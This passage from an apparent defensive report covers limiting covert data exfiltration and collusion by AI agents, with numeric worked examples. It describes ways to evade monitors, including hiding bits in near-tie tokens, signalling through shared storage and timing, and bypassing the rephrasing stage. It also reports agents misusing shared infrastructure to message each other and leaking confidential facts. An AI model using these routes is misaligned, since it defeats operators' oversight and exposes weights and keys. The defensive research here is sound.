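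The method works like a series of bets that tampering is taking place. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the software multiplies it by:

$$E = 1+\lambda\,(A-q)$$

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch with a wide enough gap and 0 if it doesn't. The value *q* is a cautious estimate of how often *A* is 1 for honest answers, and λ is the size of the bet, which the software sets before it reads the answer.

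Suppose *q* is 0.2 and λ is 2.5. An answer with a wide-gap mismatch triples the evidence, and an answer without one halves it. If the server is honest, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. If tampering raises the rate of wide-gap mismatches to 0.6, the evidence passes 200 after about 14 answers.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used seven different gaps, averaged the evidence from them and raised an alarm when the average reached 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, no matter how long monitoring continues. The guarantee requires the operator to measure *q* while the server is known to be honest, and to measure it again if the users' prompts, the model or the software change.

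The method was tested on four models with simulated streams of 250 answers. It caught every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no alarms on honest streams.

An attacker who knows the seed can tell which tokens the trusted machine will expect and make changes only at near-ties. The table shows some results for this attacker.

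| Model | Hidden rate (bits per token) | Streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models use only some of their specialised blocks, or experts, for each token. Their honest answers contained more wide-gap mismatches, which made it easier for the attacker to hide information. Small rounding differences may change which experts the model uses, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

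### Why the earlier rule failed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the three-group rule from the 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues, who had not specified how to combine results from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez's team chose to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. This version flagged at least 98% of honest streams but none from an attacker without the seed.

The false alarms are unsurprising because the honest test sets contained about 52,000 to 112,000 tokens. Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would wrongly flag about 5 to 11 tokens in a set as dangerous.

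More seriously, the missed attacks hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, more than the 0.08 bits implied by the 0.5% limit. The attacker sent only tokens that were likely under the model, so the rule classified the mismatches as suspicious instead of dangerous. That limit works only if suspicious tokens remain as rare as they are in honest traffic, so an operator who relies on it must also limit their number, for example by slowing down accounts or servers that produce too many.

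### What can leak before the alarm

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest rate tested for an attacker who knows the seed was about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking 1 TB would take about 270 trillion tokens, which is about five months of Google's output for outside developers by the earlier estimate for agent traffic. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens, or 12 answers of ordinary length.

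The 250 answers in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test contained about 70,000 tokens. At that rate, an attacker could have sent eight keys without raising an alarm.

A key can also leak before the method raises an alarm. On Qwen3-32B, the method caught the attacker who lacked the seed after a median of nine answers. By then, the model had sent out about 4,000 tokens, which could have carried more than 700 bits at the estimated hidden rate. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that their method may slow the theft of weights enough but does not prevent the theft of small secrets.

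The simulated receiver also needed the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Some AI services return these with each answer, but Anthropic's standard interface does not. Withholding these probabilities would block the attacks as tested, although an attacker could still use a slower code that relies on the text alone.

A replay check can't catch a misaligned model, because the trusted copy writes the same reply. Defences against such a model have to restrict or change the text.

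### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If a text takes an average of three bits per token to encode, its perplexity is 2³ = 8. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 have a perplexity of at least 100,000.

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed checking all outgoing text with a small model and blocking or flagging any text that is too improbable according to the model. The filter could be useful despite many errors. If 1 GB a day got through unfiltered, a thief limited to that data would need 2,000 days to take 2 TB of weights.

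However, an attacker can still hide data in text that passes the filter. If the filter allows up to four bits per token, the counting argument behind Theorem 5.1 shows that the attacker can send up to that amount, which is only about a quarter of the maximum. A replay check can set a much lower limit because it uses the seed, which removes nearly all the randomness from honest text.

One commenter on Karvonen's post argued that compression is strictly better than filtering, because an operator can compress text that is predictable enough to pass the filter and then lower the output cap, which sets a hard limit on the number of bits. Karvonen replied that a filter is still useful when the attacker controls only some of the machines, and that an operator can filter the text before compressing it.

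The commenter also pointed out that compression could avoid sending the bits that encode random choices. In the earlier example, a strong model answers "yes" 90% of the time, and a weak model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability. Each compressed answer takes one bit on average, of which 0.47 bits is the strong model's randomness and 0.53 bits is the relative entropy between the two models. If both sides share the random numbers, in principle only the 0.53 bits has to cross the boundary, and this would fall to zero if the weak model matched the strong model's probabilities exactly.

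### Trusted rewriting

Rewriting can remove hidden signals whether they come from the model or from altered software, provided the rewriter runs on a separate, trusted machine. The rewriter doesn't need to detect the signals first.

Wartime and postal censors also reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the receiver replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The question revealed that the exact wording had mattered.

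Signals in the meaning of a text can survive rewriting. Suppose an agent has to mention five of 20 true facts about a company. There are 15,504 ways to choose them, so the choice can carry 13.9 bits even if the rewriter changes every word and puts the facts in a standard order. An agent could send a 256-bit key in 19 such reports. The operator can reduce this capacity by requiring the agent to report all 20 facts, or by letting trusted software choose the five.

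Rewriting may also introduce mistakes into honest users' quotations, legal wording or computer code, where small changes matter. If the operator also uses replay checks, the log has to contain the text from before the rewriting, or honest answers will not match the replay.

### An egress monitor for agents

Metere's 2026 egress monitor combines several of these methods in a gateway for an agent's messages. It is designed for cases where someone has already manipulated the agent into leaking data but the software running the monitor is sound. An operator worried about a compromised server would need to run the monitor on a different machine.

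The text part has ten stages, which clean up each message, look for secrets and control when the message is sent. The first stage removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "о" in "password", and puts structured fields in a standard order. Later stages search for login credentials and long strings of code-like text, standardise synonyms and contractions, and have a language model rephrase the whole message using a fixed prompt.

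Metere recommends immediately switching on the harmless stages, such as removing invisible characters, which nobody needs. Stages that might damage a legitimate message first run in an audit mode that shows the operator what they would change.

The monitor also keeps a leak allowance for each destination, which refills over time like a token bucket. It deducts from the allowance when data looks suspicious. For example, 43 characters of base64, a common way to write binary data as text, can carry up to 258 bits, so the monitor would deduct 258 bits. A message that hides a key in natural sentences may use none of the allowance, because the scanner detects no suspicious string. The allowance therefore doesn't replace a cap that counts all output.

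Metere tested the monitor with 15 programs that hide data in text, images, audio or message patterns. Metere measured the remaining leakage as the mutual information between the hidden bits and those the receiver recovered. The monitor reduced this to zero for every channel except the average brightness of images, which it could limit but not eliminate without ruining the pictures.

These results cover 15 known methods, and an attacker who invents another could hide more than they show. The rephrasing stage is the broadest defence against unfamiliar codes in the wording, but the monitor sends messages on without rephrasing them when the language model is unavailable. An attacker could therefore bypass this stage by overloading the model, if they were able to. An operator protecting a small secret should hold messages until the model is working again.

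## Limiting signals between agents

The limits described so far keep data inside a protected system. Agents within that system can also do harm by acting together, for example when one prepares a false invoice and another approves it. To prevent this, an operator needs to know how much information the agents would have to exchange to coordinate.

### How many bits coordination takes

Suppose the agent that prepares payments finds out when the auditors will be away and tries to get the approving agent to approve an invoice during one particular ten-minute slot in the coming week. A week has about 1,000 such slots, so naming one takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97).

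As in the earlier payments example, a signal to go ahead takes only one bit. Two copies of the same model that would each approve the invoice don't need to exchange any message.

Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, worked out a general rule. Outside events decide one agent's action *X*, and a second agent has to choose an action *Y* that fits it. Over many rounds, the first agent has to send at least this many bits per round:

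$$R \ge I(X;Y)$$

In the invoice example, *Y* has to equal *X*, so the mutual information is the full 9.97 bits. Two bidding agents need far less to avoid bidding for the same contract. If the first is randomly assigned one of ten contracts, log₂(10/9) = 0.15 bits per round is enough for the second to bid for a different one.

These figures apply only when the right action depends on something the second agent can't see. If the agents may use any slot they like, they can follow a rule they agreed on in advance. Cuff and colleagues give the example of seeding a random number generator with a time stamp, which lets separate parties match their actions without communicating.

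The table shows the best possible chance of success under different caps. It assumes that all 1,000 slots are equally likely, that acting and waiting are equally likely, and that the two copies always agree.

| Bits the first agent can send | Right slot out of 1,000 | Right choice between acting and waiting | Same decision by two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
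| 5 | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A cap on output can stop agents from agreeing on a time to act, but only if it also covers when they send messages. Otherwise, an agent allowed to send only one bit could wait for the right slot and then send "go". To block a signal to act, the operator has to leave the agent no choice about what it sends or when. No cap can stop two copies of an agent from independently making the same decision.

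### Coordination without messages

People can often coordinate without communicating if one option stands out. Game theorists call that option a focal point. For example, when two strangers have to name the same number between 1 and 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this too. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and ran each question 90 times with the options in different orders. They measured success by the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

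$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of players and *m*ⱼ is the number who choose option *j*. If seven of ten agents choose one option and three choose another, the index is (42 + 6)/90, or 53%. Random choice among five options would give about 20%.

When the instructions were simply to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. When the instructions were to coordinate, the models did as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. Prompting the models to choose the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to or above the human level. Longer reasoning did not help. Models from the same family matched substantially more often than mixed groups.

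These games test whether models can match each other's choices and give no evidence that they would collude against an operator. But matching choices can weaken a safeguard even when no agent intends harm. If a preparing agent and an approving agent each miss 5% of false invoices, 0.25% get past both when their errors are independent, but 5% get past when the agents are copies that miss the same invoices.

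### How signals travel

When agents do need to communicate, one can signal through any output that another can observe. The channels counted earlier fall into four paths between agents.

| Path | Example | What the operator has to count |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | a planning agent sends a coding agent a request | the content, number and timing of messages |
| Shared files and memory | ten agents edit the same project notebook | every change that another agent can see |
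| Side effects of tools | one agent opens a ticket and changes the next ticket number | every shared resource that a tool can alter |
| Training data | a company trains a new model on an agent's old answers | the whole data set |

Agents can easily get around a cap on direct messages if they share storage. Suppose each agent may send other agents only one of 16 standard requests an hour, which carries four bits. If it can also rewrite a shared 10 kB notebook once an hour, it can send another 80,000 bits. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) mention a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents working on separate tasks turned shared infrastructure into an unauthorised message board.

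A cap also has to cover a longer period if the receiving agent has memory. An agent that can send one bit a day to another agent with permanent memory can identify one of 1,000 slots in ten days. If the operator erases the receiving agent's memory each night, and nothing else keeps a record, the bits can't accumulate.

### Free exchange and a trusted intermediary

If every agent can contact every other, the number of links grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents have 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 two-way links, but only ten if all messages pass through one trusted intermediary.

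The table assumes that each link can carry 100 bits a day in each direction.

| Layout for ten agents | Two-way links | Total capacity per day | Most that one agent can get to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exchange | 45 | 9,000 bits | 900 bits |
| One intermediary | 10 | 2,000 bits | 100 bits |

Under free exchange, one agent can send another 100 bits directly and 100 more through each of the other eight agents, if they all help. The intermediary removes these indirect routes. Half of its 2,000 bits go in and half come out, so the agents can send each other at most 1,000 bits a day in total. With 100 agents, free exchange would need 4,950 links, while the intermediary would need 100.

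The intermediary also gives the operator one place to put messages into standard form, release them on a schedule and keep a log. It should be ordinary software where possible, because another copy of the agents' model may pass on the signals it is supposed to remove. An attacker who takes over the intermediary can read and alter everything the agents send.

Central coordination may also improve the agents' work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams across 260 configurations, six sets of tasks and models from three companies. Teams without central checking tended to spread errors more than centrally coordinated teams.

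### Protocols that leave no room for signals

Cryptographers have tried to design rules of communication, or protocols, that prevent hidden signals altogether. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) started from games such as poker, where two players who secretly share information about their hands have a large advantage.

Players can deal cards securely over a network, but the protocols for doing so need random numbers. A cheat can choose those numbers to carry a message, and nobody can detect this if the messages have enough entropy. Lepinski and colleagues therefore aimed to prevent the signal by splitting the protocol into two stages:

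1. Before the deal, the players complete every step that needs random numbers. Cheats can signal at this stage, but they have no cards to tell each other about. The players also exchange random strings in sealed envelopes, which give each player a secret key that no accomplice can predict.
2. During the game, every message is public and each move has only one valid message. The sender proves that the message is correct, and the proof also has only one valid form. If anyone sends something else, the honest players stop the game.

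The protocol adds no new channel, but players can still signal through their moves. In draw poker, a player can replace any of 32 combinations of cards, so the choice can carry up to five bits.

Lepinski and colleagues proved that the guarantee requires a finite game, moves that everyone can see, and some physically private channel such as the envelopes. For example, no collusion-free protocol would exist if poker players announced only how many cards they were replacing, and not which ones. The players must also have no outside channel, such as a cough or the timing of a message.

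Sealed envelopes have no exact digital equivalent. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) proposed sending every message through a mediator that re-randomises it, meaning it replaces the sender's random choices with new ones.

In a simplified example, any even number below 1,000 means yes and any odd number means no. A sender answering yes could hide almost nine bits in its choice of even number. The mediator adds a random even number to the message and subtracts 1,000 if the total reaches 1,000 or more. The answer is still yes, but the receiver learns nothing about which even number the sender chose.

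The players need to trust this mediator only to prevent collusion. If it is dishonest, cheating players can communicate through it, but the protocol still protects honest players' secrets and gives correct results. Alwen and colleagues also noticed that a player can signal by quitting. In a protocol with 15 rounds, a player can quit in any one round or not at all, which gives 16 options, enough to send four bits. They built protocols for two basic tasks, and later worked with other cryptographers to extend the approach to any joint computation.

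Neither approach stops participants from signalling through the decisions they are entitled to make. Alwen and colleagues describe a US auction of radio spectrum in which bidders signalled to each other and divided the licences at low prices, although the rules prohibited explicit collusion.

These protocols are a poor fit for open-ended language. A request for a summary has many acceptable answers, so a receiver can't accept only one. A mediator could reword the summary, but it would have to know which differences in meaning are unimportant, and the agent could still signal through its choice of facts. A conversation also has no finite list of moves, and other agents usually can't see an agent's tool calls. Copies of a model may share a plan from their training, as if players had talked before the game.

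An operator can come closest to a collusion-free protocol when agents exchange small forms whose values trusted software can check.

### Detecting signals in agents' messages

If agents have to write freely, the operator may try to detect covert signals instead of limiting them. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) covers agents from different companies that meet in a shared marketplace or review system. No company can inspect another's model, so a monitor can use only the agents' messages, tool calls and timing.

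Ghanem's planned experiment has groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, of which up to half collude while bidding for contracts, reviewing grant applications or checking code. The monitor sees between a quarter and all of their activity. The colluding agents typically need only one to three bits per round, for instance to say which supplier should win. The paper's accuracy figures are placeholders, so it does not yet contain experimental evidence of how well the detector works.

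Its mathematical argument does not depend on those figures. Let α be the monitor's false-alarm rate and ε the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Then no monitor can do better than:

$$\text{detection rate} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

If the relative entropy ε between colluding and honest behaviour is 0.005 nats, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 6% of colluding groups. Agents that send more bits per round generally have to depart further from honest behaviour, which raises ε and makes them easier to catch.

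The bound also rises as evidence accumulates. Over 100 independent rounds, the total reaches 0.5 nats and the bound rises to 51%. A monitor that sees only a quarter of the messages could catch at most 26%. Monitoring is therefore most useful against fast signalling, and an operator has to limit slow signalling by other means. Ghanem notes that agents have less room to signal when tools accept only structured inputs in a standard form.

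Pandey and colleagues measured what monitors could detect in the incident-routing experiment described earlier. The sender was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, working from 64 invented records. The researchers scored each monitor by the chance that it would rank a manipulated message as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

General-purpose monitors scored 0.49 to 0.50. A monitor given the manipulated agent's method for choosing messages scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on sets of 16. It caught 56% of the manipulated sets at a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. But its score on sets of 16 dropped to 0.540 against a second signalling method that kept the overall mix of messages the same.

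These monitors were not told which private record was behind each message. When Pandey and colleagues gave a monitor the private detail and the code, it identified every manipulated set. An operator can therefore improve its chances of detecting covert signals by logging what each agent has read alongside what it sends, though this can still fail if the sender and receiver share a secret key.

Honest agents also leaked information, stating at least one administrative detail in 18.8% of their messages despite instructions not to disclose any. Replacing each message with its standard form reduced the receiver's success at reading the manipulated agent's signal from 100% to 49.95%, about the same as guessing.

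Agents may also develop signals without an attacker's help. Dineen and colleagues found that some pairs of recent models learnt, through repeated work together, to pass on a fact that one of them had been told to keep confidential.

### Traits that pass through training data

If a developer trains a model on an agent's outputs, that agent can influence another long after it has finished its work. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that broke the required format, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When both models shared the same base model, the student often picked up the teacher's trait. The researchers found similar effects with computer code and written reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment.

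van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three models. They trained each student on 10,000 replies of up to ten numbers. In one test, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a control student whose teacher had no special preference. The effect varied widely, though. It was weaker in Gemma, a Google model, and almost absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral.

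They also tested whether using single digits instead of numbers from 0 to 999 would weaken the effect. A number from 0 to 999 can carry 9.97 bits and a single digit only 3.3, so this cut the data's capacity by two-thirds. They expected less transfer but found more for every animal except the panda. They suggest that using fewer distinct numbers concentrates the signal.

This is strong evidence against relying on format alone. Every reply in the training data was valid, and a simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda teacher's numbers from the control's, with a score of 0.53. But 100,000 single digits can carry about 332,000 bits, while choosing one of ten animals takes only 3.3 bits. Training combines tiny statistical differences across the whole data set, so limiting each answer gives little protection. A limit on the whole set would have to be so low that the data would be useless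 for training.

Putting an agent's output in a canonical order may not remove a covert signal either, because the signal can be carried by how often each item appears, which sorting doesn't change. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher model's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number appeared. The new data still produced 40 to 92% of the original subliminal learning effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

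Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it is a fragile result of training with adapters. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, and it depended on the background instructions. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training, 12.9% without them, and 8.9% before training.

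Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim that adapters are the cause. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But other ways of constraining training also strengthened the effect, and full training transferred the trait when given far more data. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full training in a small Pythia model. Full training therefore seems to reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

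Using a different model family for the student helps more. Tang and colleagues counted how many students favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

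These results are for numbers, but Feng and colleagues note that traits can pass between model families through ordinary text, apparently because subtle traces of meaning survive filtering.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new training tasks, and reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer of traits without harming the student's performance. A developer can also train a control student on data from an ordinary teacher and compare the two students, but this finds only the traits the developer thinks to test for.

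### What the limits cost in teamwork

**Caps on each link** barely reduce performance when agents need to exchange only a few standard facts. Pandey and colleagues' receiver performed just as well with a cap, because it needed only the destination. The bug-fixing agent described earlier did much worse with typed fields, because it needed an explanation. An operator should therefore set each link's cap according to the task, and should not link agents that never need to communicate.

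**Delays** make it harder for agents to agree on a time. If the intermediary releases messages only once an hour, an agent can't signal a particular ten-minute slot by sending "go" when the slot begins. But each message waits half an hour on average, so a discussion of ten messages takes about five hours longer. Delays also don't stop one agent from signaling another to act if the action can wait.

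**Mixing model families** reduces both subliminal learning from numbers and agents' tendency to make the same choice, but it can also make honest cooperation harder. Aharon and colleagues warn that capable agents may fail to coordinate if they disagree about which option is obvious. In a search and rescue, for example, they might go to different meeting points. Mixing families gives less protection when the evidence clearly favours one decision, because different models may still reach it independently.

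**Reducing the number of shared stores** removes large channels between agents, but the agents may then repeat each other's work. The operator can keep one shared notebook that only trusted software can write to, using checked fields from each agent. Agents can then still share basic facts, such as which files are finished, but can no longer leave each other detailed explanations.

For some tasks, the operator can avoid these drawbacks by using fewer agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that teams brought diminishing returns once a single agent performed well enough, and that the extra work of coordination seemed to hurt performance on tasks involving many tools. If one agent already does such a task well, the operator may lose little by using it alone, and will have no links between agents to limit.

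## Setting the limit in two worked examples

An output limit protects a secret if a theft takes longer than the operator needs to detect and stop it, or longer than the secret stays valuable:

time to leak > time to detect and respond, **or** time to leak > useful life of the secret

A limit is enough if it makes stealing the secret take longer than either the secret's useful life or the time needed to detect the theft. If the secret would expire first, the limit works even if nobody ever notices the theft. A limit that relies on detection fails if the alarm fails, so the operator has to test both the limit and the alarm.

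### How long detection takes

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures how long intruders stay in a network before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage cases the median was 122 days, and intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. In 48% of investigations, the victim did not find the first evidence itself.

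IBM's annual survey gives longer times. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. These figures are means, which a few very long cases can raise, so they aren't directly comparable with Mandiant's medians.

Beating the median is not enough, because half of all intrusions last longer. If the chance of detection is the same every day, as Brown and colleagues assume in their formula, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability

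$$2^{-T/m}$$

where *m* is the median detection time. To hold the thief's chance to 1%, the operator has to make the theft last 6.6 times the median. That is 93 days for a median of 14, and about 810 days for a median of 122.

These medians come from ordinary company networks. Brown and colleagues point out that a theft should be easier to spot on an inference server because the server does one predictable job, but that its load varies enough to hide a theft. An operator should therefore start with the published figures and replace them once it has measured its own detection time.

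### From the rule to a cap

The operator can turn the rule into a cap in six steps:

1. Estimate the secret's smallest useful size in bits, after compression and without anything the receiver already knows.
2. Choose the period the limit has to cover. This is the secret's useful life or the time to detect and respond, including a safety margin, whichever is shorter.
3. Set a leak budget for that period that is smaller than the secret's smallest useful size. For a key, leave enough bits unknown that nobody can guess the rest.
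4. Divide the budget by the number of days, then subtract what could leave each day through channels the operator can't close, such as timing.
5. Divide the result by the fraction of the output that an adversary can fill with secret data. This fraction is 1 unless a check lowers it.
6. Share the resulting cap among all sites, servers and copies of the agent, and compare it with what users need at the busiest time.

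If the cap is too low for users, the operator can reduce the output, improve detection, replace the secret more often or move it out of reach. If the operator raises the cap instead, it should recalculate how long a leak would take and have a named person accept the risk.

### Example one: an inference cluster

Suppose, in round numbers, that a cluster holds a model with 1 TB of weights and writes 1 TB of text a day, which is about 500 billion tokens. Compression shrinks the text tenfold, so the operator can cap the link at 100 GB a day. A thief who uses the full 100 GB each day needs 10 days to take the weights.

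Suppose the operator also runs replay checks that limit hidden data to 0.03 bits per token, about the rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The day's text can hide 15 billion bits, or 1.9 GB, so the theft takes about 530 days. If the thief first shrinks the weights 16-fold, to 62.5 GB, the theft takes 33 days.

The link allows 100 GB a day and the wording allows 1.9 GB. The stolen data has to pass both limits, so the thief can take only the smaller amount. The checks therefore slow a one-day theft to 530 days, with or without compression. Compression's tenfold slowdown does not raise this to 5,300 days, because compression only shortens the description of the text. The same 500 billion tokens still reach customers, and each can still hide 0.03 bits.

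The lower limit holds only while the checks work. If an attacker takes over the checking machine, or learns which answers it will check, the limit goes back to 100 GB a day. The attacker could then send out the compressed weights in 15 hours.

The operator also has to check the text after decompression. If a compromised server sends encrypted weights instead of a compressed answer, the weak model outside will decode them into fluent text. A perplexity filter would probably pass this text, but a replay check would show that the strong model did not write it.

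| Limits in force | Most that can leak in a day | Time for 1 TB of weights | Time for a 62.5 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB link | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| 100 GB link | 100 GB | 10 days | 15 hours |
| 100 GB link, checks at 0.08 bits per token | 5 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| 100 GB link, checks at 0.03 bits per token | 1.9 GB | 533 days | 33 days |

The rate of 0.08 bits per token follows from the 0.5% limit that Rinberg and colleagues reported. The last column assumes that the terabyte holds 16-bit weights. If the model already uses 4 bits per weight, a thief might shrink it only about fourfold, and the 33 days would become 133.

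If the company replaces the model after six months, a 33-day theft would finish well within the model's useful life, so the operator has to rely on detection. The theft succeeds 19% of the time if the median detection time is 14 days, and 83% of the time if it is 122 days. To reduce the chance to 1%, the operator would need a median of five days.

Alternatively, the operator could slow the theft. To make it take 122 days, with no safety margin, the operator would have to lower the hidden rate to 0.008 bits per token or cut the cluster's text to about a quarter. Without working checks, the operator would have to cap output at about 0.5 GB a day, 1/200 of what customers use.

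### Room for busy periods

If a cap equals average traffic, it delays customers whenever traffic rises above that average. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a 24-hour record of requests from Microsoft and found that the busiest minute had 1.7 times the day's average rate. In three five-minute windows, the busiest second had 1.6 to 4.2 times the window's average rate.

Short bursts of traffic are common. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *TokenScale* that traffic on Microsoft's Azure service was in a burst 47% of the time, with each burst lasting 2.3 seconds on average. In another record, about 25% of requests would have exceeded the capacity of a system built for three times the running average.

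Traffic also follows a daily cycle. On the platform studied in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. If day and night each last 12 hours, daytime traffic is 1.7 times the average. All these figures are for requests, so an operator still has to measure the bytes on its own link. Each answer goes out over several seconds as the model writes it, which may smooth out the shortest bursts.

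In the example, a token bucket can absorb short bursts with almost no loss of security. The average rate is 1.2 MB per second, and the daytime rate is about 2 MB per second. A full minute at 4.2 times the daytime rate needs about 0.4 GB of extra credit, which shortens a 10-day theft by six minutes.

Allowing for the daily cycle weakens the limit more. Customers need 85 GB during the day and 15 GB at night, while a steady refill supplies 50 GB in each half of the cycle, so the bucket would have to hold 35 GB to cover the daytime shortfall. A thief who started with a full bucket would still need 9.7 days to take the full weights, but only 6.6 hours to take the compressed copy, compared with 15 hours without the bucket.

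The operator can avoid such a large bucket by setting a higher rate for the day and a lower one for the night. This is practical because busy periods are fairly regular. *WarmServe* (2025) describes a simple method that predicted peak load with an average accuracy of 92.7%. With these day and night rates, the compressed copy takes at least 8.8 hours.

Sharing one cap among several models also reduces the headroom they need. In three weeks of traffic from Alibaba, *C2CServe* (2026) found that one model's peak often came while another was idle, so total demand was smoother than demand for any single model. But a shared cap also lets a thief on one server use the allowance of every idle model.

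A thief can use spare capacity without delaying customers. If the operator sets a constant cap of 170 GB a day to cover daytime demand, 70 GB goes unused on an average day, which is enough to send out the compressed copy in less than a day. Filling the whole link would instead make customers' requests fail. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* raised that case, asking whether someone wouldn't notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours.

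### What a lower cap costs

The operator can make a low cap less disruptive by choosing which requests wait. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) distinguishes interactive requests, where users notice every delay, from batch jobs, where thousands or millions of requests arrive together and only the total time matters. The operator can send interactive answers first and hold batch results until night.

The table applies this to the example cluster. All the figures are illustrative and assume the day-and-night pattern above, a 0.4 GB bucket, enough batch work to absorb the delays, and no replay checks. The staff hours are guesses at the time needed to manage priorities, exceptions and complaints.

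| Cap per day | Time to leak a 62.5 GB copy | Daytime output delayed | Features lost | Extra waiting | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 GB | 5 hours | none | none | none | 2 |
| 170 GB | 8.8 hours | only on unusually busy days | none | none on a normal day | 3 |
| 100 GB | 15 hours | 41% | same-day batch results | 12 hours for batch jobs | 10 |
| 50 GB | 30 hours | 25% | same-day batch results, full-length answers, word-by-word display | up to 12 hours for batch jobs; chat users wait for the whole answer | 20 |
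| 0.5 GB | 125 days | more than 99% refused | nearly all outside use | not applicable | 40 |

At 50 GB a day, the cluster can keep up only if the model rewrites every answer in a short form. The table uses the ratio from the competition mathematics tests, which would shrink the day's text to 39 GB, but ordinary conversation may not shrink as much.

Lowering the cap from 100 GB to 50 GB is much worse for users and gains only 15 hours. No cap that keeps the service running gives the operator anywhere near the 14-day median time for detection. For this cluster, the operator would do better to keep the cap at 100 GB and put its effort into replay checks and faster detection.

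### Example two: an agent that can read a key

Suppose an agent reviews confidential code and files 40 bug reports a day, using the typed form described earlier. Each report carries at most 17 bits. The agent can also read a 256-bit encryption key. Sixteen reports can hold the whole key, and at one report every 36 minutes, the agent files the sixteenth nine hours after the first.

A common standard is to replace keys every 90 days. Tenable's *Ensure KMS encryption keys are rotated within a period of 90 days*, a checklist item for Google's key management service, sets this as the maximum. To keep the whole key from leaking in that time, the agent would have to send less than 2.8 bits a day, which is about one report every six days. Even that limit is too high, because nearly the whole key would have leaked by the end of the 90 days. To leave 128 bits unknown, the agent could file only one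 report every 12 days.

The owner could replace the key more often. Google Cloud recommends regular replacement because it limits the damage from a compromised key. But at 680 bits a day, the owner would need a new key every four and a half hours to keep 128 bits unknown. Replacement also doesn't protect files that stay encrypted under the old key. If a thief has copies of those files, the old key remains useful for as long as the information in them is useful.

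Checking the reports helps, but not enough. With the partial checks described earlier, a report carries 2.3 bits and the key takes just under three days to leak. Detecting the leak is no more promising, because every report is valid and a misaligned model would pass a replay check.

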